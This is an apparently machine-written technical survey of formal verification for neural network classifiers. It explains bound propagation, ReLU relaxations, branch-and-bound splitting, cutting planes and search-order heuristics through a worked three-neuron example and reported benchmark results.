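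Smaller boxes reduce the undecided area but increase the number of undecided boxes. If we cut the square into boxes with sides of about 0.027, the boundary passes through 387 of the 65,536 boxes. If we halve the sides again, it passes through 773 of 262,144. Garajová and Mečiar, in *Solving and Visualizing Set Inversion Problems*, describe an algorithm called SIVIA that maps a region in this way. It sorts boxes into those inside the region, outside it or still undecided, and the user chooses how narrow an undecided box may become before the algorithm stops splitting it.

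A search for the nearest alternative can ignore most of the boundary. Once it has an incumbent at distance 4.95, it can prune undecided boxes farther away than that, such as those near (7, 1.71), which are more than 6 away. It must still process the undecided boxes close to the optimum, where small boxes tend to cluster.

### What a tolerance guarantees

A continuous search never settles those last boxes, so it usually needs a tolerance. In each row of the table, any box of the same size with a smaller lower bound contains only rejections. The distance to the lowest corner is therefore a lower bound on the decision distance. The highest corner is an approval, so its distance is an upper bound. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search can stop at a side of 0.027 and return (3.4727, 3.4727), which is an approval at most about 0.055 farther away than the nearest one.

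A tolerance can also apply to the score. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, study procedures that decide whether any point in a bounded region meets a set of conditions. A δ-complete procedure answers either that no point meets the conditions or that some point meets them when they are relaxed by at most δ. If both are true, it may give either answer.

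Suppose we ask whether any x and y from 0 to 3.46 have a product of at least 12. The largest product is about 11.97, so the correct answer is no. With δ = 0.05, the relaxed condition is a product of at least 11.95, which some points meet, so the procedure may answer yes or no. With δ = 0.01, no point meets the relaxed condition, so the procedure must answer no.

Gao and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists for a wide range of functions, including the sine, although no algorithm can decide the exact question in general once the formulas combine ordinary arithmetic with the sine. Their proof uses the same idea as a Lipschitz bound. They lay a grid over the region, fine enough that each function changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point, and evaluate the functions on the grid to a fixed precision. Finitely many approximate calculations therefore cover the whole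 region.

Searching a full grid would be far too slow. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) describes a branch-and-prune method that first shrinks each box without losing any solutions. If the function's computed range on the remaining box is too wide for the chosen δ, the method halves the box. Otherwise it reports a solution within δ.

The answer "no such point" is a proof for any value of δ, but the other answer may describe only a near miss. Gao and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for safety checks, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe shouldn't count as safe. But a near miss, like an input exactly on the boundary, is no use to a loan applicant. A search that tests every incumbent with the actual classifier avoids this problem, because its tolerance then affects only the distance.

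### An early application to neural networks

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) applied Lipschitz search to neural networks in a tool called DeepGO. The tool computes the lowest and highest values an output can take while some of the inputs vary. To handle several inputs, it nests one-dimensional searches. For each value the outer search tries for the first input, a complete inner search over the remaining inputs finds the best result. If each search took ten steps, two inputs would need 100 runs of the network and eight would need 100 million. Ruan and colleagues reduce the number of runs with an adaptive version that always continues the most promising open search.

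The running time depends on how many inputs vary, and much less on the size of the network. On six small networks with two inputs each, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds. For a network with 1,000 neurons, it took 1.8 seconds, while the MILP-based tool SHERLOCK took almost eight minutes. The times for SHERLOCK came from an earlier paper and a more powerful computer.

Ruan and colleagues also tested image classifiers with up to 19 layers, on MNIST digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They let only eight of the 196 pixels vary. For one image of a zero, DeepGO calculated that the network's confidence in "0" would stay between 74.36% and 99.98% whatever the values of those eight pixels, so the decision could not change. The result does not cover inputs that change any of the other 188 pixels.

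The reported range is also not proven when K is estimated. The paper shows how to derive valid constants for several types of layer, but to speed up the search it recommends estimating K as the steepest slope found so far, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. It argues that the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, so the search still converges. But the search stops after finitely many steps, possibly before finding the steepest slope, so the estimate may still be too low.

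*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the nested search and the same estimate, which suit models whose internal workings are unavailable. When the weights are available, verifiers that aim for proofs now generally use them to compute bounds layer by layer with linear relaxations. These bounds remain valid when every pixel can vary, but they can be loose.

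## Bounding the output of a neural network

A neural network classifier usually computes one score for each decision and returns the decision with the highest score. To discard a box, the search must prove that the original decision's score stays above every other score throughout the box. A verifier, a program that tries to prove such properties, can treat the difference between two scores as the network's output, so it only has to bound a single number.

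Interval arithmetic gives such a bound quickly, but it ignores that many neurons depend on the same inputs. Linear relaxations track this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of two numbers.

### A network made of linear pieces

Each neuron in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get a value z. It then applies the ReLU function, which outputs max(z, 0). The neuron is active if z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs 0.

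Both cases are linear, so fixing the state of every neuron reduces the whole network to one linear function of its inputs. This also restricts the inputs to those that produce these states, but the restrictions are linear inequalities. Maximising a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program (LP), which standard solvers handle efficiently.

Bounding the output is difficult because a neuron's state can change within a box. Suppose the verifier has proved that z stays between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active throughout the box, and if u is at most 0, it is inactive throughout. In both cases it is linear and needs no approximation. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, has a bend inside the box. If there are no unstable neurons, the network is linear on the box and its bound is exact. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations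 of states, each with its own linear function.

A network with one input and three neurons is enough to show the methods at work:

h(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1.

Suppose the decision changes if h reaches 0.75. The graph of h is a tent: h is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 0.5 and stays there. So h never reaches 0.75, but the verifier has to prove this without access to the graph.

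All three neurons are unstable. Interval arithmetic bounds the first ReLU's output between 0 and 1.5, the second's between 0 and 1, and the third's between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on h is then 1.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 2. No input reaches this bound, because x would have to be 1 for the first and third neurons and at most 0 for the second.

### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable neuron with input z and output y, the triangle relaxation replaces the equation y = max(z, 0) with three inequalities:

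- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the inequalities enclose a triangle whose remaining corner is (0, 0). The triangle contains the whole graph of the ReLU between l and u, so any bound computed from it is valid. Its area is |l| × u / 2, so it shrinks quickly as the limits approach 0. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the exact ReLU and its linear bounds the "relaxation error".

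An LP solver can handle all the triangles in a network together, but this is slow for large networks. Faster methods keep the upper line and replace the two lower lines with a single line, y ≥ αz, whose slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The new bound is always valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

### Carrying the bounds back to the input

With one line above and one line below each neuron, a verifier can bound the output without an LP solver. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, describe the procedure, which starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound, the steps are:

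1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each neuron's output with a line in its input z. If its weight in the sum is positive, use the upper line. If the weight is negative, use the lower line, because subtracting less makes the total larger.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
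5. Maximise the resulting linear function over the box, by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

A lower bound uses the same steps with the lines exchanged. The verifier also uses this procedure to find the limits l and u for each neuron, treating the neuron as if it were the output and working forward from the first layer.

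In h, the first neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its upper line is 0.75x + 0.75. The third neuron's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and its upper line is 0.25x + 0.25. The middle neuron has a negative weight, so it needs its lower line, αx. Adding these up gives

h(x) ≤ (0.75x + 0.75) − 2αx + (0.25x + 0.25) = (1 − 2α)x + 1.

With α = 0.5, x cancels and the bound is 1. This is half the interval bound because the formula uses the same x in all three neurons, but it is still above 0.75, so the verifier can't yet discard the box.

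### Splitting a neuron

The next step is to split the middle neuron into its inactive case, x ≤ 0, and its active case, x ≥ 0. Narrowing the range of x also changes the limits of the other two neurons.

| | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | Unstable, at most 0.5x + 0.5 | Active, equals x + 0.5 |
| ReLU(x) | Inactive, equals 0 | Active, equals x |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | Inactive, equals 0 | Unstable, at most 0.5x |
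| Upper bound on h | 0.5x + 0.5, so at most 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5x, so at most 0.5 |

Both bounds are below 0.75, which settles the question. They also equal the true maximum.

The split helped by narrowing the range of x, which made one outer neuron stable in each half and tightened the other. Before the split, the overestimate at x = 0, where h peaks, came entirely from the outer neurons, whose upper lines were each 0.25 too high there. The middle neuron's lower line was already exact at that point, so making that neuron exact did not reduce the overestimate there.

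Splitting neurons always finishes, whereas the continuous searches in the previous section could halve boxes on a curved decision boundary forever. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, and each split makes one of them linear, so every branch eventually ends in a linear problem that an LP solver can solve exactly. The number of branches may be enormous, though, and the improvements below all aim to discard them earlier.

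### Optimised slopes

The slope affects how tight the bound is. For h, α = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 1, but α = 0 and α = 1 both give 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. A large network has many slopes, and the best value of each depends on the others.

Xu and colleagues adjust the slopes by gradient steps, the same technique that trains neural networks. Their method is called α-CROWN, after CROWN, an earlier version that sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Gradient steps may not find the best slopes, but every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time.

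If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as an LP with full triangles, which is 1 for h. But in deeper networks optimised slopes can give a tighter bound than the LP, because they can also tighten the limits on later neurons. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h − 1.2), which is always 0. If all the slopes are 0, the limits on its input are −3.2 and 0.8, so the neuron looks unstable. An LP with these limits allows an output as high as 0.6. Changing the middle neuron's slope to 0.5 lowers the upper limit to −0.2, which proves that the later neuron is inactive. An LP solver can't adjust the limits too, because the problem would no longer be linear.

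### Multipliers for the split decisions

Splitting a neuron adds a condition, such as x ≤ 0, that the bound should account for. An LP solver includes it as another inequality. The backward procedure makes the split neuron linear but then maximises over the original box, including inputs that break the condition. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett point out in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that a split may therefore fail to tighten the bound.

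A split can even loosen the bound. In the case x ≤ 0 of h, the middle neuron is 0. If the verifier keeps the outer neurons' old limits to save time, it gets h(x) ≤ x + 1. The maximum of x + 1 over the original range is 2, whereas the bound before the split was 1. That maximum is at x = 1, which violates x ≤ 0.

*Beta-CROWN*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), solves this by adding a term for each split. In the example, the term is −βx, where β is any number from 0 upwards. It is never negative when x ≤ 0, so adding it keeps the upper bound valid for this case:

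h(x) ≤ x + 1 − βx = (1 − β)x + 1.

With β = 1, the bound is 1 again. The verifier adjusts each β and the slopes together by gradient steps, and every non-negative β gives a valid bound.

The multiplier restores the bound of 1, but reaching the 0.5 in the table required new limits for the outer neurons. Wang and colleagues can optimise those limits too, but doing so for every subproblem takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) save computation by updating only the split neuron's limits during the search. A search on h that did the same would also have to split both outer neurons before every bound fell below 0.75.

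The multipliers also detect contradictory splits. Suppose the search makes the middle neuron active, which requires x ≥ 0, and the first neuron inactive, which requires x ≤ −0.5. No input satisfies both. If the third neuron is inactive too, the formula for h becomes −2x, and its maximum over the original range is 2. No neurons are left to split, and the bound is still too high. Xu and colleagues proved that a search using plain bound propagation can get stuck like this, and they used an LP solver to check such cases. With multipliers for the two conditions, we can make the bound as low as we like, which proves that the subproblem is empty. Wang and colleagues proved that their method is complete without the LP solver.

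### Cutting planes

Even the best slopes and multipliers treat each neuron's relaxation separately. At x = 0, the triangles allow the three neurons in h to output 0.75, 0 and 0.25, although the true outputs are 0.5, 0 and 0. Two further inequalities rule this out:

- ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5
- ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x) ≤ 0

Both inequalities hold for every x because increasing a ReLU's input never lowers its output or raises it by more than the input increased. Their left-hand sides add up to h, so h is at most 0.5 and the verifier needs no split.

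Inequalities like these are called cutting planes, or cuts. They remove some of the false solutions that a relaxation allows but none of the true ones. General MILP solvers rely heavily on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that such a solver could sometimes quickly solve a problem on which the best specialised verifiers timed out, occasionally without any branching.

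GCP-CROWN lets the backward procedure use any linear cut, with a multiplier for each one. A cut can connect neurons in different layers and can include the switch variables from the MILP encoding, which are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The cuts come from an ordinary MILP solver with branching turned off, which runs on the computer's main processor while a graphics processor (GPU) carries out the search. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, at an average of less than five seconds each.

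### Cuts from branches already ruled out

MILP solvers have difficulty producing cuts for large networks. BICCOS, a method introduced by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search. A standard search discards a branch once it has proved that the branch contains no counterexample, but BICCOS also turns that proof into a cut for the other branches.

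Suppose the search has ruled out the branch in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. If s₁ and s₃ are their switch variables, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

Unlike an ordinary cut, this can remove real inputs. Removing them is safe because the search has already proved that none of them is a counterexample.

In the same search tree, however, this cut adds nothing. If the search split neuron 1 first, the branches on its active side have s₁ = 1, which satisfies the cut. On the inactive side, the search has already ruled out the case in which neuron 3 is inactive. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the proof and computing the bound again. If the proof still holds with only the inactive state of neuron 3, the cut becomes s₃ = 1, and every branch can use it.

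BICCOS explores the tree level by level instead of going deep first because shallow branches depend on fewer splits and so give shorter cuts. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees that start with different splits. A cut found in one tree is valid in all of them. After a short time, the method continues with only the most developed tree.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The table gives the number of problems each method verified. The last column gives the number of problems for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most any sound verifier could verify.

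| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with MILP cuts | BICCOS | Possible at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

MILP cuts did not help on these networks. The inferred cuts settled five or six more problems on each benchmark, a modest gain compared with the 43 and 17 that remained unsettled. On CNN-B-Adv, a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the share of verified images rose from 47.5% with β-CROWN to 49.0% with MILP cuts and 54.5% with BICCOS, out of a possible 65.0%.

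The 54.5% is for a version that also uses MILP cuts when the network is small enough. Inferred cuts alone, with shortening, reached 52.0%. On the oval22 benchmark, where the networks are also small, inferred cuts alone verified 73.3% of the problems, MILP cuts verified 83.3%, and the combined version verified 86.7%. All of these methods are now part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

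### Bounding several neurons together

The two cuts for h are multi-neuron bounds, because each relates the outputs of two neurons. Computing such bounds for the whole network can be too slow. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons, all in the same layer. They select neurons whose individual relaxations seem to loosen the output bound most. Their scheme creates 4 combinations of signs for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so they stop at three.

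For each inequality, they fix the neurons' states in every possible combination, bound the left-hand side in each case and keep the loosest result. In the first cut for h, the left-hand side is ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x). It is 0 if both neurons are inactive, at most 0.5 if only the first is active, and exactly 0.5 if both are active. The second neuron cannot be active alone. The loosest result is 0.5, which is the constant in the cut.

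Shmuel and Katz added the method to a verifier called Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness problems for small, fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. With single-neuron bounds, Marabou solved 202 of them within a time limit of nearly four hours per problem. It solved 301 with the partial method, but only 94 with multi-neuron bounds for nearly all unstable neurons.

The advantage varied by network. On one eight-layer network, the partial method solved 98 of 100 problems, single-neuron bounds solved 33, and the full method solved none. But on a network that also multiplied neurons together, the full method solved all 36 problems and the partial method solved 29. The verifier used multi-neuron bounds only once, before the first split, because repeating them for every subproblem would have taken too long.

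### Functions other than ReLU

Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, or multiply internal values together. The backward procedure works for any function that the verifier can enclose between two lines. Splitting is harder to extend to these networks. A ReLU has an obvious place to split, at 0, and is exactly linear on each side. Each part of a split sigmoid is still curved, so splitting reduces the relaxation error but doesn't remove it.

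Shi and colleagues developed a method called GenBaB for such cases. It chooses the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. Calculating this during the search would be slow, so GenBaB prepares a table of good split points in advance. Building the table took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes for the models they tested, and each model needs only one.

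GenBaB was tested on CIFAR-10 images, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 1/255. For most networks, the test used 100 images that a basic bound could not verify and an attack could not break. On a small network using the sine function, α,β-CROWN without splitting verified 4 of the 100 images, and GenBaB verified 60. Most of the improvement came from a better rule for choosing which neuron to split. With that rule and every split in the middle of the range, GenBaB verified 56. On a network using GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, the number verified rose from 44 without splitting to 82 with GenBaB, and choosing better split points than the middle accounted for 8 of the additional images.

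On a small vision transformer, an image classifier that multiplies and divides internal values as well as using ReLU, splitting raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49 out of 67. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 47, so also splitting the other functions added just two. Gains were also small for LSTMs, networks that process their input as a sequence. On the two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, GenBaB verified 20 and 14 of 100 images, compared with 16 and 9 without splitting.

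The same approach can cover calculations outside the network. Shi and colleagues checked a network that plans the output of power plants, together with the equations for the electricity grid. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB verified the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting. Akinwande and colleagues computed bounds for a controller network together with the equations of the system it steers, over several time steps. Their search splits both the neurons and the ranges on which it approximates the equations.

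### A few tight bounds or many cheap ones

GPUs have strengthened the case for bounds that are quick to compute, even if they are looser. The backward procedure consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can perform for many subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues processed 200 or 400 at a time. LP solvers are hard to run in parallel in this way.

Wang and colleagues compared several bounding methods on 100 robustness problems for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem. All the methods in the table use the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split.

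| Bounding method | Average branches | Average time | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP with triangle relaxation | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| Relaxation tighter than the triangle, on a GPU | 12,005 | 382 s | 7% |
| Optimised slopes without multipliers, on a GPU | 119,523 | 695 s | 17% |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |

The LP method took about 2.3 seconds per branch, and β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond. β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches and still finished in a tenth of the time. The branch counts exaggerate the difference in tightness between the two methods' bounds, because more than a third of the LP searches reached the time limit before finishing. The times for the other methods also come from their own authors' reports.

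Faster computation explains only part of the result. The tighter relaxation in the second row beat the bounds in the third, which are faster to compute but lack multipliers for the splits. On a deeper network, β-CROWN needed 205 branches on average, compared with 401 for the LP method, and took 6 seconds instead of 2,751. Wang and colleagues' bounds can be tighter than the LP's because their method also optimises the limits on intermediate neurons.

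β-CROWN also verified more images than a method based on semidefinite programming, a type of relaxation that is typically tighter than linear ones but takes far more computation. On a network for handwritten digits, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of 200 images at an average of 21 seconds per image, while the semidefinite method verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN also verified more images on all six CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison. When a bound is too loose to verify an image, a search that uses faster bounds can keep splitting, but a method that computes a single very tight bound ends there.

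## Choosing what to split and where to search first

Even a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems a second can run out of time if it splits them badly. The number of subproblems it must bound depends on how it splits each one and, in some cases, on which one it works on next.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

An input split cuts a box in two along one feature. A neuron split separates the inputs that make an unstable ReLU active from those that make it inactive. A search can mix the two, so Akinwande and colleagues describe each subproblem as a set of inputs paired with a list of neurons with fixed states.

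In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) give a tiny network on which input splits never finish. It computes the larger of two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Before any split, linear bounds give an upper limit of 1.5. In a square with side s and its top corner at (1, 1), they give 1 + s/2, which approaches 1 as the square shrinks but never reaches it. The second neuron stays unstable in every such square, because y can be larger or smaller than x. Splitting that neuron once proves the limit of 1, because the output is x when the neuron is inactive and y when it is active, and neither can exceed 1.

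Input splits would work here if the verifier only had to prove that the output stays below 1.1, since squares with sides of 1/8 are small enough for that. They work best when there are few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which generate advice for aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Thirty splits in a row can halve each input's range six times, leaving a box 1/64 of the original width in every direction. Many neurons are likely to be stable in a box that small.

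In an image with 784 pixels, 30 input splits narrow the ranges of at most 30 pixels. A neuron split constrains a weighted sum of many pixels, so it can restrict all of them together. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* describes input splitting as intractable for images and neuron splitting as necessary.

### One scheme for earlier verifiers

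In 2018, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex and Planet, two earlier verifiers based on solvers for logical formulas, were both forms of branch-and-bound. Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every neuron and repairs the values that break a constraint. If it repairs the same ReLU too often, it splits that neuron. Planet sets the neurons' states one at a time and uses the triangle relaxation to check whether each partial combination is still possible.

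Bunel and colleagues described both verifiers in terms of a search order, a splitting rule and a bounding method, which let them change one part at a time. They built one version that splits neurons, one that halves the input with the widest range, and one that uses "smart branching". Smart branching computes a quick, rough bound for both halves of every possible input split, then makes the split that brings the bound closest to a proof.

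On 188 ACAS Xu properties, smart branching settled 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.3% in two hours. On a subset of 20 properties, smart branching needed about a tenth as many subproblems as halving the widest input. But switching from neuron splits to input splits made little difference by itself, even with only five inputs. Input splits helped mainly because every subproblem remained an ordinary box, so candidate splits could be tested with a quick bound.

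The rest of the improvement came from recomputing the whole relaxation after every split. This took about two seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but the search needed far fewer subproblems because the bounds were tighter.

### Trying a split before making it

A verifier can try every split with five inputs, but a large network may have thousands of unstable neurons, so verifiers use a quick score to narrow the choice. BaBSR, a later rule from Bunel's group, estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and chooses the neuron with the highest estimate. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced a more careful rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), which uses the estimates only to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes tighter bounds for both halves.

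The network from the previous section shows what a trial can reveal:

h(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1.

Suppose the decision now changes if h reaches 0.6. Splitting the middle neuron completes the proof, since it gives an upper bound of 0.5 in both halves. Splitting either outer neuron gives an upper bound of 0 in one half but about 0.67 in the other, so that half needs another split. If the verifier tries all three splits and compares the higher bound from each, it will choose the middle neuron and finish with three subproblems instead of five.

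*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trial to two steps. For each of 10 or 15 shortlisted neurons, the verifier splits that neuron, splits a second neuron in each half, and scores the four resulting subproblems. It does this only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and then returns to a faster rule.

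One score for a trial split is based on how many other neurons it stabilises. If the split stabilises a neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores about 2.3. Balanced splits score higher because a split that helps only one half leaves the other almost as hard as before. A trial split can also show that a neuron is active in both halves. The neuron is then active throughout the subproblem, so the verifier never has to split it.

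Lookahead helped most on NAP, a benchmark whose properties are defined by patterns of active neurons. With BaBSR as the basic rule, the verifier Marabou solved 30 of the 235 problems without lookahead and 47 with it. With other lookahead settings, it solved between 36 and 47. On four networks for handwritten digits, with 500 problems each, the effect of lookahead ranged from three fewer problems solved to eleven more.

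Davis and colleagues also compared lookahead with FSB in α,β-CROWN, on six image classifiers. Among the problems that required splitting and had no counterexample, FSB solved 411 and lookahead solved 413. Lookahead's average speedup ranged from 15% to 24% across the networks. On easy problems, trials take more time than they save. In Marabou, lookahead increased the time for one easy problem from 0.22 seconds to 2.48 seconds, but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 seconds to 66.

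### Learning from false counterexamples

If a bound is too loose to prove a property, the verifier runs the real network on the input where the bound is worst. It already has this input, because computing the bound meant setting each feature to one of its limits. If the decision doesn't change, the input is a false counterexample, and the error must come from the relaxation.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* uses the false counterexample to choose the next split. In its example, neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4. At the false counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0, and the upper line is too high by 1 for A and by 2 for B. Splitting B therefore removes the larger error, whereas a rule that favours wide ranges would split A.

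The method multiplies each neuron's error by its influence on the bound and splits the neuron with the highest product. It counts only errors from upper lines, because the verifier can already reduce lower-line errors by adjusting the slopes.

The table gives the average number of branches and the average time per problem for this method, BaBSR and FSB on three CIFAR-10 networks. All three methods were run within α,β-CROWN.

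| Network | BaBSR | FSB | False counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s |
| Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s |
| Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s |

A few hard problems dominate these averages, as the median number of branches was never above 52. On the wide network, the new method needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, but a few very large searches made its average worse. FSB needed the fewest branches on all three networks, although on the deep network its trials took more time than they saved by reducing the number of branches.

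Measuring the errors at the false counterexample accounts for only part of the improvement. On the deep network, measuring them at the centre of the box instead raised the average number of branches from 8 to 11. Including the lower-line errors raised it far more, from 9 to 976 on the problems that both versions solved. The location mattered more on the wide network, where using the centre raised the average from 52,884 to 79,847.

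Ignoring lower lines can also make the score miss the best split. The middle neuron of h enters the upper bound through its lower line, so it would score 0 at every input, even though splitting it completes the proof. The score measures a neuron's own error but not how much splitting it would tighten the bounds on other neurons.

### Cutting along a slanted line

In the network that computes max(x, y), splitting the second neuron cuts the square of inputs along its diagonal, y = x. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts directly in the input space. It takes the linear bounds on an unstable neuron and cuts where they equal zero. It then changes to new axes, one perpendicular to the cut, so that it can enclose each piece in a box and use ordinary bound propagation.

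For neurons in deeper layers, the upper and lower linear bounds differ, so a cut can produce three pieces: one where the neuron is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and one where its state is still unknown. The search may therefore never finish, whereas ordinary neuron splitting always does.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a verifier that halves the range of one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut created fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the problems. On one problem, DCut's proof had 17,532 verified subproblems, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the problems, because it solves linear programs for every cut.

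### Removing parts that need no more search

A bound that fails to rule out a whole box can still rule out part of it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to shrink boxes between splits. Suppose x and y both range from 0 to 1, and the linear bounds prove that any counterexample must satisfy x + y ≥ 1.5. Since neither x nor y can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.5. The box shrinks to a quarter of its area without a split.

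Neuron splits give inequalities of the same kind, such as x ≤ 0 for the inactive case of the middle neuron in h. A smaller box tightens the limits on the other neurons. The verifier gets the new limits by evaluating each neuron's existing linear bounds on the smaller box, without repeating the whole bound calculation. For one network in the paper, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation.

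Shrinking the box is less effective when an inequality involves many features. If 100 pixels with values from 0 to 1 must add up to at least 50, that rules out half the inputs. But the box can't shrink, because whatever value one pixel takes, the other 99 can still bring the sum to 50. Zhou and colleagues' second method, complete clipping, therefore applies the inequality itself when it bounds each neuron. With one inequality, the verifier only has to find the best value of a single multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting a list of candidates. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a standard LP solver restricted to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate.

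Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. It works with both input and neuron splits and is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition again in 2025.

### When the order matters

For the yes-or-no problem, a single counterexample ends the search, so a good order can save a lot of time if a counterexample exists. If none exists, the search has to close every subproblem. It prunes by comparing each bound with a fixed threshold rather than an incumbent that improves over time, so finding good inputs early doesn't help. Every order then produces the same tree, as long as the splitting rule depends only on the subproblem being split.

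Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, tested an order designed to find counterexamples quickly. Their tool, Oliva, gives each open subproblem a score based on two signs that it may contain one:

- **The bound is far on the wrong side of the threshold.** The network is then more likely to violate the property somewhere in the subproblem.
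- **The subproblem is deep in the tree.** Many of its neurons have fixed states, so there is less relaxation error to explain why the bound still fails.

One version of Oliva always follows the branch with the higher score. The other sometimes picks a branch at random in case the scores are misleading, and does so less often as the search goes on.

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with a basic search on 690 robustness problems for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The basic search used the same bounds and neuron-splitting rule but took subproblems in the order it created them. The median speedup was about 2.2 and the largest was 81. On problems with a counterexample, the median speedup was about 2.5 for one CIFAR-10 network and 3 for another. On problems without one, Oliva took about as long as the basic search, as expected from the argument above.

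One of their results is harder to reconcile with that argument. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, the greedy version of Oliva solved 154 of 173 problems, and the basic search solved 42. If only the order differed, nearly all of the 112 extra problems should have had counterexamples. But in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Oliva on 100 problems for the same network, and it proved the property for 69 and found counterexamples for only 10. If the two sets of problems are similar, something other than the order must have contributed to the gap.

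Ren and colleagues compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems across all five networks. Oliva found more counterexamples (44 versus 7) but completed fewer proofs (284 versus 364). The two tools also compute bounds differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search order.

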